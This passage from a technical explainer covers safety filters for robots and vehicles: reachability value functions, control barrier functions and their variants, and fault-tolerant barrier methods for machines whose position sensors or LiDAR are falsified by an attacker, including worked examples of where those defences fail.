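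Li also compares the methods in general terms. HJ reachability on a grid can handle four or five state variables and takes from seconds to hours, while a CBF filter finds its command in milliseconds once someone has supplied the barrier. HJ reachability deals with several obstacles more easily, because the designer only has to redefine ℓ as the smallest of the margins. With CBFs, each obstacle adds a constraint to the QP, and there is no guarantee that any command satisfies them all.

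### When the value function is itself a barrier

The safe set of every valid CBF lies inside the viability kernel. The CBF's filter can keep the car in that set forever, and the infinite-horizon kernel is the largest part of the constraint set in which some controller can do so.

Conversely, Choi and colleagues noted in 2021 that the infinite-horizon value function V, if differentiable, is a valid CBF with the largest possible safe set. This V does not depend on time, so ∂V/∂t drops out of the HJ equation, which then requires max over u of ∇V·f(x, u) ≥ 0. Inside the safe set, −α(V) is zero or negative, so V satisfies the CBF condition for every α.

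For the Dubins car, V is not differentiable everywhere. While the car is heading towards the obstacle, V is the larger of h_left and h_right, since the car may escape to either side. The two are equal when it heads straight for the centre. Turning slightly left from this heading raises h_left, and turning slightly right raises h_right, so V has a crease there and no gradient. For this reason, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the infinite-horizon value function a CBF candidate rather than a barrier function in the classical sense.

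The safe set has a corner at the same heading. Smoothing V would round the corner off and change the set. In some cases no differentiable function works. For example, Hirsch and colleagues point out that no ordinary CBF can certify that a system can stay inside an open square.

### Why the HJ controller is a poor filter

The controller derived from V is too cautious for steering, as it was for braking. Whenever the Dubins car is heading even slightly towards the obstacle, the controller applies a full turn, whether the obstacle is 100 units away or 3. Once the car has turned away, V equals ℓ, and the controller allows any input that does not bring the car closer again, so the car would never reach a goal on the far side of the obstacle.

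Switching to the HJ controller only when V is almost zero lets the car approach the obstacle, but makes it swerve near the boundary. Suppose the car is rounding Li's obstacle close to the edge, and the nominal controller steers to cut the corner. Following the edge would take a steady turn of 0.5 radians per second, but the switching controller cannot choose that command. Instead, the nominal controller steers inwards until V falls below the threshold, the safe controller steers outwards at 3 radians per second until V recovers, and the cycle repeats. Choi and colleagues add that the scheme is sensitive to errors in the numerically computed gradient of V, which determines the direction of the emergency turn.

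### The control barrier-value function

The CBVF, which Choi and colleagues introduced in the same 2021 paper, builds the permitted rate of approach into the value function. They multiply the margin at each later time s by a factor that grows with s:

B(x, t) = min over disturbance strategies, max over control signals, of the smallest e^(γ(s−t))ℓ(x(s)) for s between t and 0

With γ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 1 metre two seconds from now counts as 2.7 metres. A margin that shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ(s−t)) therefore keeps a constant score. B equals the current margin ℓ whenever the controller can keep the margin from shrinking faster than this, whereas V equals ℓ only if the controller can keep the margin from ever dropping below its present value.

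The equation for B follows from looking a short time δ ahead. Under optimal play, B(x, t) is the smaller of two numbers, the lowest weighted margin during the next δ seconds and e^(γδ)B(x(t+δ), t+δ), which is the value of what comes afterwards. For small δ the factor e^(γδ) is about 1 + γδ, so the later value differs from B(x, t) by about δ(∂B/∂t + ∇B·F + γB). Letting δ shrink to zero gives

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − B, ∂B/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇B·F(x, u, d) + γB }, with B(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

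Setting γ = 0 recovers the ordinary HJ equation. For a positive γ, neither expression in the braces can be negative, so wherever the solution B has a gradient, some input keeps B' ≥ −γB against the worst disturbance. This is the robust CBF condition with α(h) = γh.

The safe set does not change, though the values inside and outside it do. The factor e^(γ(s−t)) is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of any margin, and B(x, t) ≥ 0 holds for exactly the same states as V(x, t) ≥ 0.

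For a model x' = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x)d, the filter is again a QP:

minimise ½|u − u_nom|² over u in U, subject to ∂B/∂t + ∇B·(f(x) + g(x)u) + min over d of ∇B·w(x)d + γB ≥ 0

The worst disturbance does not depend on u here, so the filter can find it first and then solve for the command. Because B already accounts for the input limits, the QP has a solution at every state where the gradient exists. A hand-made barrier does not guarantee this, as the time-gap rule for the braking car showed.

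The filter usually leaves a choice of inputs where B equals ℓ. Where B is less than ℓ, the maximum of the expression with γB is zero, so only the inputs that attain this maximum satisfy the constraint. Raising γ enlarges the region where B equals ℓ, which explains why the double integrator in the previous section reached its target with γ = 0.5 but not with 0 or 0.2. In that simulation, the acceleration could be up to 0.5 in either direction, a disturbance pushed the position at up to 0.2, and the horizon was 5 seconds. Choi and colleagues also ran the machine from another state with no disturbance, a constant disturbance of 0.1, and the worst disturbance, and it stayed inside the constraint set each time.

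They then gave the Dubins car turning limits of ±3 and set γ to 10, which lets the margin shrink by 63% in a tenth of a second. The CBVF filter guided the car around an obstacle with a smoother steering signal than the switching controller, and the car still reached the goal in time.

In a second Dubins test, Choi and colleagues compared the CBVF filter with an ordinary CBF filter that used the infinite-horizon V as its barrier. (V has creases for this car, but the route did not cross any.) Both filters kept the car safe, but only the CBVF filter let it reach the goal. This difference came from the horizon, not the rate term. The CBVF guaranteed safety only until the end of the run, so it could allow states from which the car would crash later, while the CBF filter had to keep the car safe forever. They suggest the finite version for tasks that end, or for walking robots, whose motion divides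 into separate phases, but its guarantee no longer holds if the task runs past the horizon.

Like V, B takes the true state as its input. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives error bounds from recorded errors, to extend the method to uncertain states. These bounds hold with a chosen probability as long as new errors resemble the recorded ones, but an attacker can cause errors that don't.

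### Repairing an imperfect barrier

Engineers often have a barrier h that is nearly right. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start the HJ computation from it. Their algorithm, refineCBF, sets B(x, 0) = h(x) instead of ℓ(x) and then applies the usual backward steps.

The starting point matters if the computation stops early. A computation that starts from ℓ begins with the whole constraint set and removes states as the horizon grows. Halfway through, the set still contains states that are safe only for a while. If the computation starts from a valid barrier, the set is safe at every step as it grows towards the viability kernel.

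If the initial barrier is not valid, Tonkens and Herbert prove a weaker property. Each new set lies inside the union of the viability kernel and the previous set, so a step never adds an unsafe state. The final set lies inside the kernel. Until the computation reaches that set, the function guarantees safety only for the horizon computed so far.

They also compute the function with γ = 0, which makes it an ordinary HJ value function, and use a positive γ only in the filter. This is allowed because some input already keeps V from falling, so the filter's weaker requirement, V' ≥ −γV, can always be met. Using γ = 0 in the computation also avoids the finite horizon that comes with a positive γ there.

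If Li's car is heading almost straight at the centre of the obstacle, the filter with γ = 1 does not intervene until the car is 3.31 from the centre. It requires a turning rate of 0.9 at a distance of 3, 2.4 at 2.5, and the full 3 at 2.31. The full turn from 100 units away came from applying a different rule to the same safe set.

Tonkens and Herbert tried the refinement on four simulated systems, with γ = 5 in every filter:

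- A car in cruise control started with a barrier that was exact except that it ignored air drag and rolling resistance. Including them enlarged the safe set, most of all at high speed, and the car could hold its desired speed of 24 m/s for longer before it had to slow down behind the car ahead.
- A Dubins car with a turning limit of 0.5 started with an ellipse drawn around an obstacle with flat sides. This barrier used only the position, so it could not work in a filter. The HJ steps added the dependence on the heading, and the car reached its goal safely.
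- A planar quadrotor started with a barrier from a linearised model. It let the quadrotor crash in one task and kept it from a safe goal in another. The refined version solved both problems.
- A pendulum started with a safe set defined by a backup manoeuvre. Refinement turned it into an explicit function and enlarged it.

The quadrotor example shows that a barrier can be too cautious in one part of the state space and too permissive in another, so no single safety margin could correct it. In all four examples the final set was the viability kernel or close to it, although the theorems guarantee only that the set is no larger than the kernel.

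*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) adds bounded disturbances to the theory and runs the refinement on real ground vehicles and quadcopters as they move. The robots adapted to obstacles that appeared unexpectedly and to wind missing from the original model. A faster version, HJ-Patch, updates the function only locally. The 2026 paper also distinguishes two forms of the equation. One allows the function only to decrease, so it finds the largest safe part of the original set but cannot enlarge a cautious one. The other, which contains ℓ − V, can also enlarge the set.

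Refinement could also help after an attack or a failure. When a detector shows that part of the steering or braking is lost, the old barrier is a reasonable first guess for the weakened machine. But it probably counts some unsafe states as safe, so the weaker guarantee applies, and the machine has to stay safe until the computation has converged.

### Discounting the past instead of the future

The CBVF works well over a finite horizon, but over an infinite one the factor e^(γ(s−t)) grows without limit. If a machine cannot avoid ending up in the failure region and staying there, this factor multiplies its negative margin, and B falls without limit. The value can also jump at the edge of the safe set, and the equation may have several solutions.

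A discount factor that shrinks with time does not solve this problem, although most infinite-horizon problems in control use one to keep the values bounded and make the solution unique. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows why. A safe machine has a non-negative margin at all times, and the discount shrinks even a large margin towards zero in the distant future, so the smallest discounted margin is zero for every safe state. The resulting function identifies the safe set correctly but is flat inside it, so it has no gradient for a filter to use. The discount also puts −γV into the equation where a barrier needs +γV.

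Their solution is to look backwards. They choose a set C of states that the safe set should include, described by a function h_C that is positive inside C, and ask which other states the machine can reach only by passing through C. These states form the inevitable forward reachable tube of C. To compute it, they follow trajectories into the past and shrink the weight of h_C the further back they go. The resulting value function solves

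0 = min{ V(x) − h_C(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V·F(x, u, d) + γV(x) }

The term γV now has the sign required for a barrier, and the weights still decrease for times further away. The solution is bounded and unique, and it is continuous if γ is large enough relative to how quickly the dynamics change with the state.

The first expression also now bounds the function from below instead of above. This function is never less than h_C, so its set contains C, whereas a CBVF never exceeds ℓ and its safe set therefore lies inside the constraint set. If the boundary of the tube is smooth, the tube is the smallest set around C in which the controller can keep the machine. Backward reachability finds the largest safe set, so a designer who uses the forward version gets a smaller one. How much smaller depends on the choice of C.

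Corners again cause problems in one of the paper's examples, where a machine with limited acceleration starts from a circular set of positions and speeds. The tube around this circle has two corner points, and trajectories leave the tube there even though the barrier condition holds almost everywhere else.

Every differentiable CBF with α(h) = γh is a forward value function of this kind. If h_C is already such a CBF, solving the equation returns it unchanged inside its safe set. A designer does not need to solve the equation exactly. Any smooth function W that is at least h_C and satisfies max over u of min over d of ∇W·F + γW ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0 is a valid CBF, and its safe set contains the whole tube. W must also stay below the margin of the constraint set, or the machine could remain in W's safe set forever and still break a safety rule.

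Choi and colleagues trained a neural network to find such a W for the circular example, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The controller should be able to keep W from falling everywhere on the boundary of the learned set, but the worst rate there was −0.0002, slightly below the required minimum of zero. This result isn't a proof, and the system has only two state variables. Choi and colleagues leave formal verification and larger systems to future work.

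### Barriers with kinks

Hirsch and colleagues approached the gap from the side of CBFs. They kept the CBF inequality but dropped the requirement that h be differentiable.

At a kink, h has no gradient to put into the inequality. Their definition uses a technique from the theory of HJ equations, whose solutions also have kinks. At a given point, every smooth function that touches h from above must have a gradient that satisfies the inequality. A continuous h that passes this test wherever h > 0 is a viscosity CBF. The word "viscosity" comes from the theory's origins and has nothing to do with fluids here. Where h is smooth, all the touching functions have the same gradient as h, so the test is the ordinary one.

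Their example is a point on a line that has to stay between −1 and 1. It moves according to

x' = x + u(x + x³)/(1 + |x|), with u between −1 and 1

and the candidate is h = 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer end. This function has a peak at x = 0, so it cannot be an ordinary CBF. For x between 0 and 1, the best input is u = −1, and then h changes at the rate −x²(1 − x)/(1 + x). With α(h) = h, the inequality allows any rate down to −(1 − x), so it holds with room to spare. The other side is symmetrical. At x = 0, functions with many different slopes touch the peak from above, but the point does not move there whatever the input is. Every slope multiplied by zero gives zero, which is more than the required −1. So h is a viscosity CBF.

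The same example shows what the rate term adds to HJ reachability. Even with the best input, a point that starts anywhere except 0 drifts outwards and approaches the end of the interval ever more slowly, without reaching it. Its smallest margin over an infinite horizon is therefore zero. The ordinary value function is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else in the interval, which is useless to a filter, and adding a positive γ to the filter afterwards does not help because γ times zero is zero. The viscosity CBF h = 1 − |x| has a slope everywhere except at the peak, so the filter can use it to determine how fast the point may drift.

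The main theorem concerns a continuous function h that is never negative, for a system without disturbance and a suitable choice of α. It establishes that the following four statements are equivalent:

- h is a viscosity CBF.
- h solves a certain HJ equation that does not involve time.
- If h is the margin from which the computation of a CBVF starts, the result is h again, however long the horizon.
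- From any state where h is positive, the controller can keep h above a curve that starts at any value below the present one and decays at the rate α allows.

If barrier functions are allowed to have kinks, they are the value functions that don't change when the horizon is lengthened. They are also exactly the continuous functions that provide a CBF's guarantee that the system can stay in the safe set and approach its boundary no faster than α permits. The theorem covers the set h > 0, which excludes the boundary. It shows that a suitable control signal exists, but doesn't provide a continuous control law or a QP that produces one. Because the theorem assumes a system without disturbance, it doesn't directly cover an attacker who controls an actuator, though the CBVF of 2021 does.

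Hirsch and colleagues prove that the larger of two viscosity CBFs for the same α is again a viscosity CBF. For the Dubins car, h_left and h_right are both barriers, so a designer can use the larger of the two and let the car escape on whichever side has more room. No smooth function can touch the resulting crease from above, so the viscosity condition holds there automatically.

The smaller of two barriers, the natural choice when a car has to avoid two obstacles, has no such guarantee. One barrier may require a left turn and the other a right turn. On either side of the ridge where the two are equal, the car only has to satisfy the smaller one, so the inequality can hold almost everywhere and still fail on the ridge. The viscosity test detects this conflict because it checks the functions that touch the ridge from above. Some of these have gradients that mix those of the two barriers so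 that the effects of steering cancel. If the car's forward motion alone makes such a function fall too quickly, no turning rate can satisfy the inequality.

### The price of the grid

These results do not reduce the computation needed to solve the HJ equation. The CBVF equation has one extra term and needs the same grid as the ordinary one. The equivalence theorem identifies which functions are viscosity CBFs, but Hirsch and colleagues leave a method for computing one from scratch to future work. With 100 grid points for each state variable, the Dubins car needs a million values. A system with six state variables needs a trillion, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

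A good initial barrier can reduce the number of steps, and local updates reduce the work in each step, but neither shrinks the grid. Tonkens and Herbert typically consider systems with at most six variables, and expect to run out of memory before processing power. For their six-variable quadrotor, they left horizontal position and horizontal speed out of the refinement. At 100 points per variable, that reduces the grid from a trillion values to 100 million. They could do this only because the constraints involved the quadrotor's height alone.

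## A wheeled robot with a falsified position sensor, and a vehicle with a falsified LiDAR

The braking car could tolerate a false position reading because the error never exceeded 5 m and its controller was designed for that limit. An attacker who fully controls a sensor can make it report any value, so no fixed margin is large enough. The machine has to rely on its other sensors, without information about which ones are reliable.

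*Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Clark, Li and Zhang, 2020) developed a barrier method for this problem, called a fault-tolerant CBF. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark, 2022) extended it to nonlinear machines with constraints such as p ≥ 0, where the input affects the distance p only through the speed.

### One estimate for each fault pattern

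The designer first lists the fault patterns, which are sets of sensors that may be faulty or compromised together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that finds its position with two inertial navigation units, a satellite receiver and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. An attacker might take over either inertial unit, or spoof the satellite receiver and the LiDAR together, so there are three patterns. The controller is given the list but not the actual pattern. The attacker can add any error to the sensors in that pattern.

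The controller then runs an extended Kalman filter for each pattern. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state by predicting the next state from the model, then moving the prediction part of the way towards the new readings. The extended version handles nonlinear models by treating them as linear near the current estimate. Each filter ignores the sensors in its own pattern, so the filter for the real pattern uses only genuine readings.

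Each estimate x̂ gets its own barrier constraint. Suppose the error of a filter with genuine readings is never more than E. The constraint uses a reduced barrier h_low = h − m, where m is the largest value that h takes within distance E of the boundary. If h_low(x̂) is positive, the boundary is more than E away from the estimate, so the true state is inside the safe set. The condition on the command u is

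∇h·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − E|∇h·Kc| + N ≥ −h_low(x̂)

The first term is the usual rate of change of h. The second accounts for the filter's corrections. K is the filter's gain and c is the matrix that converts a state into readings, so an error of E can move the estimate in the harmful direction at a rate of up to E|∇h·Kc|. N accounts for noise where h is curved and is zero if h is linear.

A command that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies the one based on genuine readings. So as long as such a command exists, the controller can act without finding out which pattern is real.

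### Dropping estimates when the constraints conflict

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a crate that blocks the road between 9 and 13 m from the left kerb. The vehicle can shift at most 1.5 m sideways before it reaches the crate. If it is now 10.5 m or less from the kerb, it can pass on the left, and if it is 11.5 m or more from the kerb, it can pass on the right. Anywhere in between, it will crash.

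Three sensors measure the vehicle's sideways position, and an attacker may have falsified any one of them. The vehicle is at about 10 m, and the sensors read 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 m. To keep the arithmetic simple, each filter in this example averages the sensors it uses.

| Sensor left out | Estimate | Safe manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.05 m | Right |
| 2 | 12.0 m | Right |
| 3 | 10.05 m | Left |

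No command satisfies all three constraints. To break such deadlocks, Clark and colleagues run a second group of filters, one for each pair of patterns, which ignore the sensors in both. Here each of them has one sensor left. The filter without sensors 1 and 2 gives 14.0, the one without 1 and 3 gives 10.1, and the one without 2 and 3 gives 10.0. The controller then follows three steps:

1. Look for a command that satisfies every constraint, and use it if there is one.
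2. Otherwise, find each pair of estimates that differ by more than a threshold θ, and compare both with the estimate that ignores both patterns. Drop the constraint of any estimate that is more than θ/2 away from it.
3. If there is still no suitable command, drop more constraints, starting with the filter whose estimate fits its own readings worst, until one exists.

The first and third estimates differ by 2.0 m, which exceeds θ = 0.8 m, so the controller compares both with 10.1 m. It discards the first, which is 1.95 m away, and keeps the third, which is 0.05 m away. It also compares the second and third estimates with 10.0 m and discards the second. Only the third estimate, 10.05 m, remains, and the vehicle correctly steers left.

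The rule never drops the right estimate, provided noise alone never separates two clean filters by more than θ/2. If pattern i is real, the filter that ignores i and every pair filter that ignores i along with another pattern use only genuine readings. Their estimates differ by at most θ/2, so estimate i passes every comparison. Any estimate j more than θ from estimate i must be more than θ/2 from the pair filter that ignores both i and j, so it fails. If two wrong estimates differ by more than θ, at least one fails, because their pair filter's estimate cannot be within θ/2 of both.

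The threshold θ must be large enough that noise doesn't eliminate the right estimate, and small enough that one command works for all the estimates that pass the comparison. In the crate example, θ has to be below 1 m because vehicles at 10.5 and 11.5 m need opposite manoeuvres. If noise alone can make clean filters differ by half a metre, no threshold meets both requirements.

The rule still works if an attacker keeps the false readings close to the true ones. As long as one command satisfies all the constraints, the controller drops none of them, and that command is also safe for the true state. The attacker can still make the machine more cautious than it needs to be.

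How far apart two estimates can be before their constraints conflict depends on the shape of the safe set. If its boundary is a straight line, the constraints never conflict, because the same direction leads away from the boundary wherever the machine is. For a disc of radius R in which the input can push the state in any direction, Clark and colleagues' condition allows a threshold on the distance between estimates of up to about 1.4R, minus a margin for noise. Two estimates near the edge that are this far apart are separated by about 90 degrees around the centre. Up to that angle, a push towards the centre from one estimate does not push outwards from the other. An obstacle like the crate is harder to handle because it leaves a hole in the middle of the safe set.

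### The guarantee and its assumptions

The 2020 and 2022 papers guarantee that the machine stays in the safe set forever with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever listed pattern occurs. The designer chooses ε. A smaller ε requires a larger error bound E, which makes the controller more cautious.

The theorem assumes that the attack follows one pattern from the list for the whole run and that no sensor belongs to two patterns. The second assumption rules out a list such as "any two of these ten sensors", because those pairs overlap. Even if the proof didn't need that assumption, the method uses m + m(m−1)/2 filters for m patterns, so the 45 pairs would require 1,035 filters, compared with 6 for three patterns.

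The sensors that remain after any two patterns are removed must also be enough to keep the estimation error bounded. For the car with two inertial units, the most demanding case leaves only one of them. That unit finds its position by adding up accelerations, so its errors normally accumulate, and the car may not meet this condition for long.

A third group of assumptions concerns the filters. The model must be accurate, and the noise must be Gaussian and, for nonlinear machines, small enough. The filter's error then stays within a bound E with the chosen probability. The machine must also start inside the reduced safe set.

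Finally, whenever estimates lie within θ of one another, a single input direction must raise h for all of them. The proof scales up an input in this direction until it satisfies every constraint, which assumes that the actuators have no limits. Zhang and colleagues added a test for whether one input can satisfy all the constraints.

Even with all these assumptions, the guarantee of safety forever was wrong. It has the same form as a theorem in Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), which Clark later helped to refute. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a one-line counterexample. A point moves randomly along a line with no control input, and h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h whenever h is positive, so the barrier condition holds. Yet a point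 that starts at zero is equally likely to be on either side of it at any later time. Without noise, the condition forces any fall in h to slow as h nears zero, but random kicks do not get smaller there, and one eventually carries the point across.

So and colleagues also derive a condition that keeps a noisy system safe with probability one. The condition requires a push away from the boundary that grows without limit as h approaches zero, which no real motor can supply.

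Zhang, Li and Clark published the journal version of their paper in 2025 with a guarantee for a finite time T instead. For a single barrier function, the probability of staying safe is at least

(1 − ε) · (h_low(x₀)/ζ) · e^(−ζT)

where x₀ is the starting state and ζ is the largest value of h in the safe set. The exponent cannot be right in general. Dividing h by 100 changes neither the safe set nor the constraint, but it makes e^(−ζT) larger. A direct calculation gives e^(−T) in its place, with T in seconds: the constraint keeps the average of e^t·h from falling before the machine first leaves the safe set, and h is never more than ζ. Even for a machine that starts at the safest point, this bound is only 37% after one second and below 1% after five. A barrier with a slower permitted rate of fall would improve it, at the price of earlier intervention.

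### The robot simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that controls its forward speed and turning rate. A change of variables reduces the robot's model to a point with position (x₁, x₂) whose acceleration the controller can choose in both directions. There are six measurements: two of x₁, two of x₂ and one of the speed in each direction, so each position coordinate has one spare sensor. The robot must keep x₂ + 0.1 ≥ 0 while it drives to a goal of radius 0.05 around the origin, which leaves only 0.05 between the edge of the goal and the forbidden region.

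As with the braking car, the barrier has to include the speed. Zhang and colleagues use h = x₂ + 0.1 + x₂', which amounts to the time-gap rule with a one-second gap. Because the boundary is straight, each estimate gives a minimum for the acceleration in the x₂ direction, and the controller can satisfy all of them by taking the highest. Conflicts come from the goal constraints, one for each estimate, which draw the robot to the origin. If a false estimate puts x₂ too high, its goal constraint can require a downward push that the true estimate's barrier forbids.

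In the 2025 version, the attack begins after one second and adds 2 to the reading of one of the x₂ sensors. A filter that weights both x₂ sensors equally then overestimates x₂ by about 1, and a controller using that estimate steers the robot toward a true position near x₂ = −1, past the limit of −0.1. In the 2022 version, the baseline treats every sensor as reliable, and the robot leaves the safe set. The robot with the fault-tolerant CBF stays in the safe set and reaches the goal.

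That baseline is easy to beat, and the 2025 version uses a better one, which looks for readings that differ from the filter's prediction by more than 0.1, identifies the faulty sensor and recomputes the command. This controller also leaves the safe set because it reacts too slowly. The fault-tolerant controller avoided this delay because it was already respecting the constraint from the clean filter when the attack began. Each comparison plots only one run per controller, which is too little to test a probability. The formal guarantee is also uninformative for this robot, because h has no maximum over the region above a straight line, so ζ is infinite and the bound is zero.

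One spare sensor is also too few for the theorem if the attacker could have chosen either x₂ sensor. The list then contains each sensor as a separate attack pattern, and the filter that excludes both sensors has no reading of x₂. It can only estimate x₂ by integrating the measured speed, so it never corrects an error in its estimate of the starting position. This error hardly matters in a short run, but for a longer one the robot needs a third x₂ sensor, because comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one.

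The change of variables depends on the robot's heading, and Zhang and colleagues make the strong assumption that the heading reading is free of attack and noise. If an attacker rotates the reading, the robot's acceleration is off by the same angle. At 90°, a push meant to be straight away from the boundary no longer moves the robot away from it, and beyond 90° the push drives the robot towards the boundary. Dropping estimates would not help, because the controller uses the same heading reading to carry out every command it selects.

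Zhang's 2020 master's thesis, which has the same title as the conference paper, reports tests of the method on a real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) keeps one constraint per fault pattern and drops constraints in a similar way, but represents the barrier with a neural network.

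### Checking position estimates against a laser scan

The robot's controller can only compare its estimates with one another. A LiDAR provides further evidence because the distances it measures depend on where the vehicle is. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses these distances to check the estimates of a vehicle that carries a map of its surroundings.

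The attacker can falsify position sensors, and can falsify the LiDAR by firing laser pulses at it that imitate reflections from an obstacle. The false points are assumed to lie within a sector about 8° wide, the limit of the spoofing hardware in an earlier attack study.

For each position estimate, the program predicts the scan a LiDAR there would produce. It divides the directions around the estimate into narrow sectors and keeps the nearest map point in each. It then searches for the shift r that best fits the predicted and measured scans to each other. To score the fit, it divides space into cells and describes one scan's points in each cell by a normal distribution. Each point of the other scan adds at most 1 to the score, and adds more the closer it is to the mean of its cell's distribution. A perfect fit therefore scores n, the number of points in that scan.

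An estimate passes only if its score falls short of n by no more than sensor noise can explain and the shift r is small. A good fit with a large r means the scan is sound but the position estimate is wrong. If the fit is poor, the LiDAR may be under attack. The program then removes one sector at a time from both scans and repeats the fit until it is good enough. It then applies the limit on r to the result.

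A nominal controller computes a command for each estimate, and if some command is close enough to all the computed commands, the vehicle uses it. If there is no such command, the controller uses the LiDAR scan comparison to eliminate estimates. If there is still no such command for the remaining estimates, the controller drops those that fit their own readings worst, as in the robot's third step.

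Safety comes from a barrier certificate that the designer computes in advance. With positive values meaning safe, this is a function h that is never more than 1, is at least 1 − q where the vehicle starts, and is zero or less in the unsafe region. Its average must fall by at most c per time step under the nominal controller, and under any command within a set distance of the nominal one. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

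1 − q − cT

If q is 0.01 and c is 0.0001, the guarantee is 89% for 1,000 steps and falls to zero at 9,900. Unlike a CBF filter, this certificate applies to only one nominal controller, so the designer has to compute a new certificate if the controller changes.

The experiment simulates a delivery drone that carries a LiDAR and two inertial units through a city. In the first scenario, the attacker shifts the position from unit 1 by −20 m along one axis. The scan predicted from unit 1 then differs clearly from the measured scan, while the scan predicted from unit 2 matches it, so the controller ignores unit 1. In the second scenario, the attacker also inserts a false obstacle 10 to 15 m away, in directions from −70° to −60°. The program removes the sector with the false points, and the scan predicted from unit 2 then matches the rest of the measured scan. The drone avoids the buildings and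 the unsafe area, but a baseline that steers by unit 1 alone enters the unsafe area.

The program chose the right unit even when the scan contained a false obstacle 10° wide, slightly more than the assumed limit. This is the useful result, because a baseline that uses only the falsified sensor was bound to fail. Zhang and colleagues don't report the probability that their certificate gives for the drone.

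The sector search divides the scan into equal sectors, and the proof assumes that one of them contains all the false points. This assumption fails when a false obstacle straddles the line between two sectors, even if the obstacle is only 2° wide. Overlapping sectors would fix this. If they are 16° wide and a new one starts every 8°, any 8° obstacle lies entirely within one of them.

The map is a more serious limitation. Like a spoofed obstacle, a van that parked after the map was made produces points in a narrow sector that don't match the map, so the program would remove them. The safe set also comes from prior knowledge, so nothing else in the method protects the drone from the van. Zhang and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

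### Attacks outside the listed patterns

The rule for dropping estimates can work against the vehicle if the attacker does something the designer did not list. In the crate example, suppose the vehicle is at 10 m and the list allows for one false sensor, but the attacker controls two. The sensors read 10.0, 12.0 and 12.1 m. The estimates that leave out sensor 1, sensor 2 and sensor 3 are 12.05, 11.05 and 11.0 m, respectively.

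The first estimate differs from each of the other two by more than 0.8 m. The estimates that ignore both patterns in these comparisons are 12.1 m and 12.0 m. Both come entirely from falsified sensors and agree with the first estimate, so the controller keeps that estimate and rejects the other two, discarding the only genuine sensor. The vehicle then steers right and hits the crate.

If the attacker added 2 to both x₂ sensors, the simulated robot would fail without any disagreement between its estimates. Every filter that uses either sensor would overestimate x₂ by 2. If each pattern is a single sensor, this includes every filter with its own constraint, so no two estimates would differ enough to trigger a comparison. The robot would head for a true position of x₂ = −2 and cross the boundary on the way.

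An attacker can also produce an attack that is not on the list by switching sensors, even while falsifying only one at a time. Suppose the attack moves from sensor 1 to sensor 2 halfway through the run. The filter that ignores sensor 1 now receives false readings, and the filter that ignores sensor 2 still carries the error from the first half. Until genuine readings correct that error, every filter with a constraint is corrupted. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the attack pattern stays the same throughout the run.

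The scan comparison could detect some attacks that the robot's rule misses. If the attacker shifts both of the drone's inertial units by −20 m, for example, neither predicted scan fits the measured one. But the published algorithm compares scans only when the two estimates lead to conflicting commands. Here the estimates agree, so the algorithm doesn't compare the scans, and the drone flies 20 m off course. Comparing scans at every step would reveal the error, but it would also rule out both estimates, so the drone would need a fallback that doesn't depend on either.

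To make a false position pass the comparison, the attacker would have to replace most of the scan, far more than an 8° sector, with the view from that position. This is easier where the surroundings look alike from different positions. Along a straight, featureless wall, a LiDAR measures nearly the same distances everywhere, so a position error parallel to the wall barely changes the fit.

A designer can respond to such attacks by adding larger patterns to the list, but only while the sensors outside any two patterns are enough to locate the machine. If they are not, several quite different states may fit the readings equally well. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* gives safety conditions for that case.

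## A vehicle with too many falsified sensors to know where it is

The fault-tolerant CBF needed a list of non-overlapping fault patterns, and the sensors outside any two of them had to be enough to locate the machine. Xiao Tan, Pio Ong, Paulo Tabuada and Aaron Ames drop both requirements in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. Their machine has p sensors. An attacker controls up to s of them, and its only other restriction is that it cannot switch to different sensors during the run. It knows the state, the model and the defence, and can make its sensors report any values, even ones wrong enough to set off an alarm. The designer knows s but not which sensors are false.

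In return, the model is simpler. It is linear and moves in time steps:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k) + e(k)

Here A, B and C are constant matrices, y is the list of p readings, and e is the attack, which is zero for every honest sensor. The theory leaves out noise. The safe set has flat sides, h(x) = Hx + q ≥ 0, with one row of H and q for each side. In discrete time the CBF condition becomes

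h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1

so that no safety margin shrinks by more than the fraction γ in one step.

### One plausible state, several, or infinitely many

A state is plausible if it fits the readings with no more than s sensors false. Suppose a parked vehicle has two position sensors, one reading 4 m and the other 10 m, and at most one is false. Both positions are plausible, and waiting won't rule either out, because the attacker can hold the false reading steady. A third sensor that also read 4 m would rule out 10 m, because the vehicle could be there only if two sensors were false.

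On a moving vehicle, a sensor can reveal more than it measures directly. Successive positions, for example, reveal the speed. A system is observable if its readings over enough time steps, together with the known inputs, determine the state. It is r-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any r of its sensors. How much the controller can find out depends on how r compares with s:

- If the system is 2s-sparse observable, only the true state is plausible. Any two plausible states would each agree with at least p − s sensors, so at least p − 2s sensors would agree with both. Those sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.
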